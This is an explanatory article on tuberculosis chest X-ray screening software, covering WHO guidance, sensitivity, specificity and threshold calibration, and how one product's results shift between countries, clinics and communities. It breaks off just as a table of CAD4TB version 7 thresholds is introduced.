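# What tuberculosis X-ray screening software shows about AI moved between populations

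## What does tuberculosis screening software do, and who relies on it?

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease that mostly affects the lungs. Doctors can cure it, but many people do not know they have it, so health programmes look for cases, often with a chest X-ray. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that reads a chest X-ray and outputs a score for signs of TB. Each programme picks a threshold, and people who score at or above it go on to a laboratory test. A threshold that works well in one country may miss more cases or use up more tests in another. Researchers have checked the same few products against laboratory results in many countries, which makes CAD an unusually well-measured example of AI moved between populations.

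The World Health Organization (WHO) published its latest yearly TB estimates on 12 November 2026. An estimated 10.6 million people developed the disease in 2025 and 1.13 million died of it, more than from any other single infectious agent (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million new cases, or 79% of the estimated total. The other 2.2 million or so were either not diagnosed or not reported. Thirty countries account for 88% of cases, and India alone for about a quarter (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). Funding in 2025 totaled $6.6 billion, 30% of the yearly target that governments are supposed to reach by 2027.

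Part of the gap comes from people who do not feel ill. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) records that national surveys have repeatedly found no reported symptoms in about half of the people with laboratory-confirmed TB in the community. Clinics that wait for patients to come in with a cough will miss these people. A chest X-ray can show the disease before a person notices it, and WHO rates it the most sensitive screening tool now available. Many rich countries X-rayed whole communities in the early twentieth century and stopped once TB was no longer a major cause of death there. Interest in X-ray screening returned in the 2000s, and portable digital machines have since made it possible to take X-rays far from a hospital.

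Someone has to read the X-rays, but many of the places with the most TB have few radiologists, and some have few doctors of any kind. Trained readers also disagree with one another, and with their own earlier readings of the same image. These two problems are the main reason countries turned to computer-aided detection (CAD).

### One person's route through screening

A woman who lives with a man being treated for TB may feel well, but WHO strongly recommends screening for household contacts, among other groups. If a mobile unit comes to her district, a technician can take a frontal X-ray of her chest, which the software then scores from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, depending on the product. Scott (2025) explains that the software is a deep neural network, a program that has learned what to look for from a large number of example images. Most products also produce a second image with a heatmap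 or boxes over the suspicious areas, according to the Malaysian Ministry of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*.

If her score is below the threshold, the programme treats TB as ruled out and she goes home, perhaps with preventive medicine. If her score is at or above the threshold, a health worker asks her for sputum, the mucus coughed up from the lungs, and sends it for a confirmatory test. This is usually Xpert, an automated molecular test that detects the bacterium's genetic material, or a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium. A positive result leads to treatment. After a negative result, the clinic should look for another cause of the abnormal X-ray. Some people cannot produce sputum, so a doctor has to judge from other signs.

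The software therefore selects people for the laboratory test rather than diagnosing them. Programmes ration that test because it usually costs more than the screening step. Even among people diagnosed with TB in 2025, only 59% had a WHO-recommended rapid test as their first test, according to Smith. The laboratory test will normally correct a false alarm, but a missed case goes uncorrected unless the person falls ill and seeks care.

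### The measures, on fifteen invented scores

In this made-up example, a programme X-rays fifteen people and gives them all a confirmatory test to find out who has TB. The software gives the five people with TB scores of 92, 81, 67, 48 and 29. The ten without it score 74, 55, 41, 36, 33, 24, 22, 18, 15 and 12. The two groups' scores overlap, as they do in practice, because old scars and other lung diseases can look like TB, and early TB can be hard to see on an X-ray.

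Sensitivity is the share of people with TB whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without TB whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | People sent for a test | Cases found | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 40 | 7 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 10 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 finds one more case but requires two more tests. Lowering it again to 25 finds the last case but requires three more. The best threshold depends on how many tests the programme can pay for and how bad it considers a missed case to be. The score only ranks an image against others, so a score of 48 does not mean a 48% chance of having TB.

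Evaluations often also report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose five people have TB and ten do not, which makes 50 pairs of one person with TB and one without. If the person with TB scores higher in 42 of those pairs, the AUC is 42/50, or 0.84. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5. Because the AUC does not depend on any threshold, it is convenient for comparing products, but programmes cannot tell from it how many cases they will miss.

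Now suppose the programme moves to a second town, where a different X-ray machine makes every score ten points lower. The ranking is the same and the AUC is still 0.84. But at a threshold of 40, the software now finds three cases out of five instead of four, and specificity rises from 70% to 80%. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. The programme could get its old results back by lowering the threshold to 30, without changing the model. Using local data to choose or change the threshold is called threshold calibration. (Statisticians also use "calibration" for making scores match probabilities, which is a separate task.) Real shifts are seldom this uniform, because they may change some people's scores and not others'.

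Screening, which tests people who have not sought care, differs from triage, which sorts patients who come to a clinic with symptoms. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* puts the share of people with TB at typically under 5% in screening and 10–20% in triage. People found through screening also tend to have earlier disease, with fainter marks on the X-ray, so a product may need a different threshold to reach the same sensitivity, or may not reach it at all. In its 2025 target profiles, WHO folded "triage" into "screening", reasoning that only the population differs, and stated that people with signs or symptoms of TB should go straight to a diagnostic test. Both terms remain common in published studies and are useful for distinguishing the two populations.

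### WHO's 2021 recommendation

WHO first recommended computer-aided detection (CAD) software in 2021. Under the guideline, the software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays, for both screening and triage, in people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO recommends TB screening (WHO, 2021). Those populations include household contacts of people with TB, people living with HIV, prisoners, miners exposed to silica, and whole communities where at least 0.5% of people have TB. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

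The expert group behind the guideline had only three independent evaluations for each of the two uses. These covered CAD4TB version 6, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR version 2, the only products with a European safety mark by January 2020. The group did not know which results belonged to which brand. For each product, the evaluators set the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity against laboratory-confirmed TB, then compared the specificity at that threshold with the accuracy of human readers in the same studies. Methodological problems prevented the group from pooling the results, so it worked with ranges. The accuracy of both the software and the human readers varied considerably between settings, and their ranges overlapped substantially. The group concluded that the two differed little.

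That standard is deliberately modest, because radiologists were never a realistic alternative in many districts. Some members of the group pointed out that general practitioners without special training often read these X-rays, and that the readers in the studies were probably better, so the comparison may have understated the software's value. But the group also noted that CAD cannot detect lung diseases other than TB, which a human reader might notice.

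To find the threshold score that gives 90% sensitivity, the evaluators needed data on people whose TB status they already knew. Their comparison therefore shows how many false alarms a product raises once somebody has found that score for a given group of people. It does not show that the same score will give 90% sensitivity elsewhere, and WHO did not claim that it would. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a co-author at WHO, describes WHO's guidance as asking each programme to set a sensitivity target and then find its own threshold with local data.

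The recommendation also does not cover chest X-rays taken from the side, or children under 15, whose TB often looks different on an X-ray. It may not hold for TB outside the lungs or for cases that doctors diagnose without laboratory confirmation. It extends to other brands of software only if external validation shows that they perform no worse than the original three.

### The six products approved in 2025

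By 2024 that last condition had become a practical problem because all three original products had new versions and many new brands had entered the market. WHO therefore invited manufacturers to submit their software for a central evaluation. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, ran the products on its own validation platform, and a WHO advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025. In June WHO announced that six products met its standards for people aged 15 and over. The patient organisation EATG reproduced the announcement as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), includes FIND's full report as an annex, with separate results for screening in communities and in health facilities.

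FIND's platform holds anonymised X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, together with laboratory results and expert readings. Every product is tested on the same images, so a ministry can compare brands without relying on a manufacturer's own data, which may contain too many obvious cases. But approval does not come with a threshold that is valid everywhere. *Beyond overall accuracy*, an October 2026 paper, points out that neither the 2021 guideline nor the 2025 statement sets one. Nguyen and colleagues add that central testing does not replace a local check, and that a programme should repeat the check after any substantial software update.

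### How accurate a screening test should be

Two months after the approvals, in August 2025, WHO published new target product profiles for TB screening tests. A target product profile tells manufacturers what a future product should be able to do. These profiles replaced a set from 2014 and apply to any technology, whether it works with X-rays, blood or the sound of a cough. WHO set accuracy targets for three types of test:

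| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to use alone | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| First or second step of two | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| Fewer cases found, very few false alarms | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

WHO used a model to work back to these numbers from two requirements. The whole process, including the laboratory test, had to find at least 60% of the cases in the population, and about 5% of the people sent for the laboratory test had to have TB. Laboratory tests have mostly been shown to work in patients with at least that level of risk, and their results are less reliable below it. For the minimum version of the third type, WHO accepted 50% of cases because a cheap and simple test might reach people who have no access to an X-ray machine.

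The minimum values are meant for populations where 1% of people have TB, and the optimal values for populations where only 0.25% do. Specificity has to rise as the disease becomes rarer to limit the number of false alarms. Among 1,000 people at 1% prevalence, ten have TB. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags nine of them, along with 198 of the 990 people without it, so the laboratory runs 207 tests to find at most nine cases. At 0.25% prevalence, a programme must screen 4,000 people to include ten with TB, and 80% specificity would produce about 800 false alarms. Raising specificity to 95% reduces that to about 200.

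### How widely programmes use it

A reliable worldwide count of people screened with CAD does not seem to exist. Nguyen and colleagues, who reviewed 66 studies and policy documents, call CAD the most advanced and widely implemented use of AI in TB screening and diagnosis. They list community case-finding, busy outpatient departments and prisons among the priority settings for it, and cite cost-effectiveness studies from India, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia. In its 2025 profiles, WHO says portable X-ray machines combined with CAD have taken screening further than programmes had managed before. A product's presence in a country does not show how many people are screened with it, because it may be used in anything from a pilot to a national programme.

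In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) studied X-ray screening in Uganda. Most of the team were based at a Ugandan research consortium. *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding*, by Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues (2025), describes a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Mobile units with digital X-ray machines screened communities with CAD, and five districts that used conventional methods served as a comparison. Some of the researchers work for the state's health department and others for DeepTek, the company that makes the software.

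## Why can one threshold give different results in two places?

At any threshold, sensitivity depends only on the scores of people with TB, and specificity only on the scores of people without it. The number of tests for each case found depends on sensitivity, specificity and the sizes of the two groups. If a threshold gives different results in two places, then the group sizes, the scores within the groups, or both differ between those places.

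Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort these differences by cause. TB changes a person's lungs, the lungs determine what the X-ray shows, and the software computes a score from the X-ray. In the paper's notation, Y is the disease, Z is the true state of the body and X is the image. Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), the share of people with the disease. Manifestation shift is a change in P(Z|Y), the state of the body in people with a given disease status. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), the image that a given body produces. For TB it is useful to divide manifestation shift in two, because changes in people who have TB and changes in people who do not have it affect different measures. That makes four kinds of change, with these effects at a fixed threshold:

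| What differs | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common TB is | Same | Same | Same | Fewer where TB is more common |
| How TB looks in people who have it | Changes | Same | Changes | More where the signs are fainter |
| Other lung conditions in people without TB | Same | Changes | Changes | More where they are common |
| How the image is made | Usually changes | Usually changes | May or may not change | Usually changes |

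When only prevalence changes, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC stay the same because none of them depends on how many people have tuberculosis or how many don't.

People with TB get lower scores when their disease is fainter on the X-ray. This happens in community screening, which finds TB at an earlier stage, and it can happen among people with HIV, whose TB tends to form fewer cavities in the lungs. At the same threshold, the software then misses more cases but raises no more false alarms. Its scores also become worse at separating people with TB from people without it.

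Scars from old TB and damage from smoking or dust raise the scores of people who do not have the disease. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit for programmes, gives the example of smoking, which may be more common in cities and can alter the texture of the lung.

A different X-ray machine or a new version of its image-processing software can shift everyone's scores. If the scores stay in the same order, as they did in the invented second town, the AUC does not change. If the new images are blurred or noisy, the scores of some people with TB will drop below those of people without it, and the AUC will fall.

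*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for changes in both how a disease appears and the imaging device, and "concept shift" for changes in the diagnostic criteria. Something similar to concept shift occurs when TB evaluations use different confirmatory tests. Culture detects some cases that Xpert misses, and these tend to involve fewer bacteria and milder disease, so the same software may look less sensitive when researchers judge it against culture rather than Xpert.

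### The same accuracy among 10,000 people

The table below shows how prevalence affects the workload of a programme that screens 10,000 people and gives a laboratory test to everyone it flags. In this simplified example, the test makes no mistakes.

| Setting | People with TB | Cases found | False alarms | Total tests | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% prevalence, 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 50 | 45 | 1,990 | 2,035 | 45 |
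| 5% prevalence, same accuracy | 500 | 450 | 1,900 | 2,350 | 5 |
| 0.5% prevalence, lung scars cut specificity to 65% | 50 | 45 | 3,483 | 3,528 | 78 |
| 0.5% prevalence, faint disease cuts sensitivity to 70% | 50 | 35 | 1,990 | 2,025 | 58 |

Where TB is ten times as common, the programme finds ten times as many cases with only 15% more tests, even though the software is no better there. Because its sensitivity is the same in both settings, the software also misses ten times as many people with TB, 50 instead of five.

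Lung scars add about 1,500 tests without changing the number of cases found, and a laboratory would notice the extra tests within days. The effect of faint disease is harder to notice because the laboratory receives only ten fewer samples out of about 2,000, even though the number of missed cases triples from five to 15.

### Prevalence seldom changes alone

Places with more disease usually have a different mix of patients as well. Medical researchers call the resulting variation in a test's accuracy the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. That paper observed that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test will perform. Most diseases range from barely present to obvious, and tests make most of their mistakes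 on borderline cases, so a population with many of these cases produces more errors.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In a study of the general population, it has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection would put the chance after a positive result at 78% using the hospital figures, but 50% using the population figures. The doctor uses the correct local prevalence both times, but adjusting for prevalence does not help if the sensitivity and specificity come from the wrong kind of patient.

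The pattern is common across medicine. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses, comparing the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it correctly cleared a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the low-prevalence studies would therefore have roughly 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the high-prevalence ones. The studies covered many kinds of test, so these figures do not predict how TB software will perform. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is a proxy for disease severity, but they could not examine this directly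 because few of the reviews had explored it.

Patients triaged for TB at a clinic tend to have more advanced TB than people screened in a village, and they are also more likely to have some other lung disease. A threshold moved from clinic triage to village screening will therefore tend to lose sensitivity and gain specificity, in addition to the arithmetic effect of lower prevalence.

### Working out the threshold from the goal

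WHO's toolkit lists prevalence as one reason different settings may need different thresholds. Whether a difference in prevalence calls for a different threshold depends on the programme's goal.

The threshold that finds 90% of TB cases is the score that 90% of people with TB reach or exceed. It depends only on how those people's scores are distributed, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. Lung scars in people without TB do not affect it either, although they cause more false positives. The threshold must be lower where the disease looks fainter on X-rays, or where the X-ray machine produces images that the software scores lower.

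A programme with few laboratory tests may prefer to limit how many it spends on each case. One way is to test only people with at least a 2% chance of having TB, which means at least one case for every 50 tests. That chance depends on the score and on how common TB is. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds of TB given the score = odds of TB before the X-ray × likelihood ratio of the score

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among people with TB than among people without it. Suppose a programme tests anyone whose chance of TB is at least 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. At 0.5% prevalence, the odds before the X-ray are 0.5 to 99.5, or 0.0050, so a score must have a likelihood ratio of at least 4.1 to justify a test. At 5% prevalence, the odds before the X-ray are 0.0526, and a ratio of 0.39 is enough. A ratio below 1 means the score is more common among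 people without TB, so at 5% prevalence the programme should test some people whose X-rays are mildly reassuring.

To turn these ratios into thresholds, one has to know how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of people without TB follow a bell curve with an average of 30, those of people with TB follow one with an average of 62, and both have a standard deviation of 15. (Real scores are seldom this tidy.) A threshold of 43 then gives about 90% sensitivity and just over 80% specificity at any prevalence. The 2% rule gives two very different thresholds:

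| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.1 | 56 | 66% | 96% | 14 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 40 | 93% | 75% | 6 |

The averages are well below 50 because most people above the threshold score higher than the minimum and have a better than 2% chance of TB. With the threshold at 43 and prevalence at 0.5%, this programme would use about 44 tests per case on average, which is within a limit of 50. But among people who score exactly 43, it would need about 300 tests to find one case. Requiring a minimum chance of TB for each person tested is therefore much stricter than limiting the average. Sung and colleagues applied a 2% minimum in their Ugandan study.

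*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives the general form of this result. The best threshold is the score at which the likelihood ratio equals

(cost of a false alarm × share without the disease) ÷ (cost of a missed case × share with it).

The 2% rule is the special case in which a missed case counts 49 times as much as a wasted test. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and its slope at the chosen threshold is the likelihood ratio. When the disease is rarer, the slope needs to be steeper, so the threshold needs to be higher.

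Many evaluations avoid stating how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm by choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that the index still implies a relative weight for the two errors, and that this weight varies with prevalence even though the chosen threshold does not. By its formula, a missed case counts the same as 199 false alarms at 0.5% prevalence and 19 at 5%. Few programmes would deliberately choose those weights or want them to change from one district to the next.

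Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, compared two blood tests for latent TB infection, in which a person carries the bacterium without being ill. Switching from one test to the other raised sensitivity from 81% to 88% and cut specificity from 99% to 86%, much as lowering a threshold would. For each additional true positive, the switch added 37.7 false positives in the United States, where they put the prevalence of infection at about 5%, but 1.5 in Ivory Coast, where they put it at 55%. They concluded that manufacturers should not set one cut-off for the whole world. Their calculation isolates the effect of prevalence by assuming that each test is equally accurate in every country, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

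Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the same point on real images. They trained neural networks for 30 medical image tasks on existing data, then changed only the mix of classes in the held-out images, making the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The AUC held steady, but thresholds tuned on the original mix no longer gave the best results on common measures such as accuracy. Adjusting the networks' outputs to the new prevalence reduced the penalty for errors by 25% on average, and required only an estimate of that prevalence. The imbalance in TB screening is far more extreme, since at 0.5% prevalence 199 people don't have the disease for each person who does.

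That kind of adjustment is safe only if prevalence is what changed. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the software flags 20.35% of people at 0.5% prevalence and 23.5% at 5%. A programme can run this calculation backwards to estimate prevalence from the share flagged, which is the idea behind Lipton and colleagues' method. But in the example with lung scars, the software flags 35.3% of people, so the backward calculation would put TB prevalence at almost 22% when it is actually 0.5%. A programme that believed this estimate and followed the 2% rule would lower its threshold, even though it was already using 78 tests to find each case.

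In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn that a change in the images can alter the scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence, and that the wrong correction can make performance severely worse. Their proposed check first estimates the new prevalence and resamples the old data to match it. If the images still differ, something other than prevalence has changed. They tested the check on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, using shifts they created by resampling public datasets.

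### What a new threshold can repair

In the invented second town, lowering the threshold fully restored the programme's original results: it again found four of five cases with seven tests. A third invented town uses the original X-ray machine, but two of its five people with TB have early disease and score 20 and 14 instead of 48 and 29. The AUC falls from 0.84 to 0.66. At a threshold of 40, the programme finds three cases. Lowering the threshold to 20 finds a fourth, but takes 11 tests instead of seven. To find all five, the programme must test 14 of the 15 people, so screening spares only one person a test.

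The second town has a threshold error, in which the scores still rank people well but the threshold is in the wrong place. The third town has a ranking error, so moving the threshold there can recover sensitivity or specificity, but not both. Recovering both would take better images, a retrained model or more information about each person.

In breast cancer screening, the same threshold has given different results on different scanners. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, set a threshold on mammograms from one manufacturer's scanner and applied it to three others. The AUC stayed about as high, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. On the worst-affected scanner, Youden's index was only 0.295. Without using any diagnoses, the researchers then remapped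 the new scores so that their overall distribution matched the old one, and the index rose to 0.651. The remapping needed mammograms from only about 250 women. But the method assumes that the two scanners serve similar women. If cancer were more common at the new site, the remapping would lower some of the high scores. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography software ran live at 12 sites in England's National Health Service, without influencing care, the scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

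The two errors can be hard to tell apart, as a Swiss study shows. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. A single threshold of 23 gave 90.5% sensitivity on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on the Philips machine. The best thresholds by Youden's index were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Using these reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised overall sensitivity slightly, from 83.8% to 85.4%. The same score had meant different things on different machines. When a programme pools such scores, a woman with cancer screened on a low-scoring machine can rank below a healthy woman screened on another. This looks like a ranking error in the combined data, but separate thresholds can correct it.

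Sensitivity on the Philips machine reached only 77.1% after the adjustment, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the software. The evidence for a true ranking error is weaker than their suggestion implies. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, and specificity was higher there than on the other two machines, so an even lower threshold might have found more cancers. The study also chose and tested its thresholds on the same mammograms, which tends to make results look better than they would on new ones.

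A cleaner comparison is to set each place's threshold to give the same sensitivity and then compare specificity. This removes the threshold error, so any remaining difference too large to be chance comes from the ranking. The AUC is a rougher guide because it averages over every threshold, including many that no programme would use. Two places can have the same AUC and still need very different numbers of tests to find 90% of their cases.

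## How far do results for one product differ between countries?

WHO reported that accuracy varied between settings in the evaluations behind the 2021 guideline, "even when using the same technology set to the same threshold". But those evaluations differed in their methods as well as their patients, so it was hard to tell how much of the variation came from the countries. A better test is to run the same software on similar patients in several countries and check every result against the same laboratory tests.

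### Seven countries, the same laboratory tests

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam. All had come to an outpatient clinic with a cough of at least two weeks, so the study tested triage. Laboratories tested their sputum with culture and Xpert Ultra, a newer and more sensitive version of Xpert. A positive result on either test generally counted as TB. People counted as free of TB if they had a negative Xpert Ultra and at least two negative cultures. FIND ran the software without knowing who had TB, and the makers never saw the images.

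At thresholds that found 90% of cases across the seven countries combined, specificity ranged from 30.9% for the weakest product to 73.5% for CAD4TB, from Delft Imaging in the Netherlands. Two others, qXR from Qure.ai in India and INSIGHT CXR from Lunit in South Korea, also reached 70%, the minimum specificity in WHO's older target for a triage test.

The figures for single countries come from the team's earlier analysis, which covered five of the products and 3,927 people, 897 of them with TB. The AUCs ranged from 0.774 to 0.819. These equal the average of sensitivity and specificity for the worst and best products at the chosen threshold, as an AUC does when each score is first converted to a yes or no. They probably understate how well the full scores rank patients, and they are not comparable with AUCs from other studies.

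For CAD4TB version 7, a threshold of 36.31 found 90% of all cases. When the researchers applied this threshold unchanged in each country, sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5%, and specificity ranged from 67% to 83.6%. The software would therefore miss 20 of every 100 patients with TB in Tanzania, but four or five in the country with the highest sensitivity. South Africa was the only country where the software reached both 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

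They then gave each country its own threshold, chosen to find 90% of that country's cases. In Viet Nam, South Africa and Madagascar, the shared threshold had been lower than necessary, and raising it increased specificity to between 77% and 81%. In the Philippines, Uganda and India, the threshold had to be lowered, which left specificity at 64% to 68%. In Tanzania, specificity fell to 47.6%.

Equalising sensitivity widened the gap in specificity between countries from about 17 percentage points to 33. At the shared threshold, part of CAD4TB's difficulty in Tanzania was missed cases, which specificity does not measure. Much of the remaining gap is ranking error, since no threshold would let CAD4TB find 90% of cases in Tanzania with as few false alarms as in Madagascar.

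Chance explains some of the spread. The number of cases in each country was modest, and every country's 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) reached 90% or higher. The study is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity at the shared threshold really differed. It is stronger evidence that specificity differed. Tanzania's interval for specificity at its own threshold ran from 40% to 55%, far below the results in the best three countries, although this interval doesn't account for uncertainty about where to set the threshold.

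Patients with fewer bacteria in their sputum tend to have fainter disease on an X-ray, which the researchers suggest as a reason for Tanzania's result. Only 25% of the Xpert-positive patients there had a medium or high amount of bacteria, compared with 56% across the whole study and 75% in Madagascar. But predicting results from a country's patient profile is risky. South Africa had many patients with HIV or past TB, both of which usually make TB harder to detect on an X-ray, yet the products performed about as well there as elsewhere.

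The difficult countries also varied by product. In Viet Nam, qXR and DrAid had lower specificity than their own averages, while INSIGHT CXR and Genki had higher. In Madagascar, specificity was below average for every product except DrAid. At 90% sensitivity in Tanzania, qXR reached 64% specificity, 16 percentage points more than CAD4TB. All the products scored the same images, so differences in patients or X-ray machines cannot explain these reversals on their own. Specificity depends on how each product, with its own training data, handles images from each place. A clinic in Tanzania that uses CAD4TB might gain more by switching products than by any change to the threshold.

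Averages over several countries hide most of this variation and can make CAD4TB's specificity in clinics look stable at about 70%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* reports 70.3% specificity at 90% sensitivity for CAD4TB version 7 in clinics in five of the same seven countries. That study recruited similar patients over some of the same months, so the two studies probably share participants and their agreement is not independent support. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* (Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues, 2024) covers clinics in Lesotho and South Africa, where 48% of the patients had HIV. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a 2025 review, gives that study's figure as 68.2%.

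### Clinics and communities in the same country

The differences among these clinics are smaller than the difference between clinics and communities within South Africa. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) ran the same version of CAD4TB on X-rays from five South African community screening studies. They included 501 people with TB and a random sample of 938 without it, using Xpert Ultra and culture as the reference. To find 90% of cases, they had to lower the threshold to 5, which gave a specificity of 44.9%. In the South African clinics that Worodria and colleagues studied, the threshold for 90% sensitivity was above 36, and specificity was at least 77%.

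The threshold had to be so low because some people with TB had very low scores. Their median score was 67.9, against 6.6 for people without TB, but a quarter of them scored below about 26 and roughly a tenth scored below 5. To find nine in ten cases, a programme has to set the threshold low enough to include many of these low scorers, and it then flags more than half of the people who do not have TB. Of the people with TB, 57% had reported no symptoms, whereas everyone in the clinic study had a cough.

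Expert readers did no better than CAD4TB on these X-rays. When they flagged any abnormality, they found 85.6% of the cases with 49.8% specificity. At nearly the same sensitivity, CAD4TB had 54.1% specificity. The low specificity in these communities therefore seems to come largely from the limits of X-rays there, and less from how the software transferred.

Communities in different countries can also need very different thresholds. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 products on 1,032 X-rays from mobile community screening in Ho Chi Minh City, Viet Nam. Of the people screened, 133 tested positive on Xpert. AUCs ranged from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.82 for CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR. The results are now out of date for most of the products, but CAD4TB was already at version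 7.

In Ho Chi Minh City, Codlin and colleagues set the thresholds to match the sensitivity of two human readers. CAD4TB found 95.5% of cases at a threshold of 46.7 and 82.0% at 64.7, so the threshold for 90% sensitivity lies between the two. In the South African communities, its AUC was 0.83, almost the same as in Ho Chi Minh City, but its threshold for 90% sensitivity was about a tenth as high. A South African programme that copied a threshold of 50 from Viet Nam would find only 62% of its cases.

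A survey team using CAD4TB version 5 in mobile health camps in rural South Africa lowered its threshold from 60 to 25 after a pilot. The team had chosen 60 because studies in clinics suggested that it would find more than 80% of TB. In the pilot of 1,090 people, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist judged abnormal. Using 25 in the main survey meant seeking sputum from about 60% of the 9,914 people X-rayed. The team confirmed TB in 99 people, about a third of whom had scored below 60. Scores from this older version do not carry over to version 7, but the threshold moved in the same direction.

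Other products also do worse in screening than in clinics. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* reports that among 2,370 adults with symptoms in Karachi, Pakistan, qXR version 2 and CAD4TB version 6 both had a sensitivity of 93%, with specificities of 75% for qXR and 69% for CAD4TB. For the 2021 guideline, FIND ran the same two versions on X-rays from six screening studies, including surveys in Viet Nam and the Philippines, screening in South African prisons and checks on asylum seekers arriving in the Netherlands. Among the 1,753 people with laboratory results, pooled specificity at 90% sensitivity was 47.8% for qXR, 34.9% for CAD4TB and 54.5% for a third product, INSIGHT CXR. The pooled AUCs of the three products ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

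The same software can give very different results even within one hospital. *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software* describes a test of qXR version 4 on patients admitted to a hospital in Lima, Peru. Among 387 patients with a cough or a risk factor for TB, sensitivity was 91% but specificity was only 32%. Among 191 patients with neither, specificity was above 90%. Only one person in this second group had a positive Xpert result, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. In the outpatient clinics of the seven-country study, the same version had a specificity of just over 70% at 90% sensitivity. Patients ill enough to be admitted to hospital often have other lung problems. A programme should therefore check what kind of patients an evaluation included before considering their country.

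### Thresholds for one version, side by side

All rows below are for CAD4TB version 7. Scott and colleagues give the maker's recommended threshold for this version as 50, while the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) gives it as 60. Where a study did not report an exact value, the table shows the limits implied by its other results.

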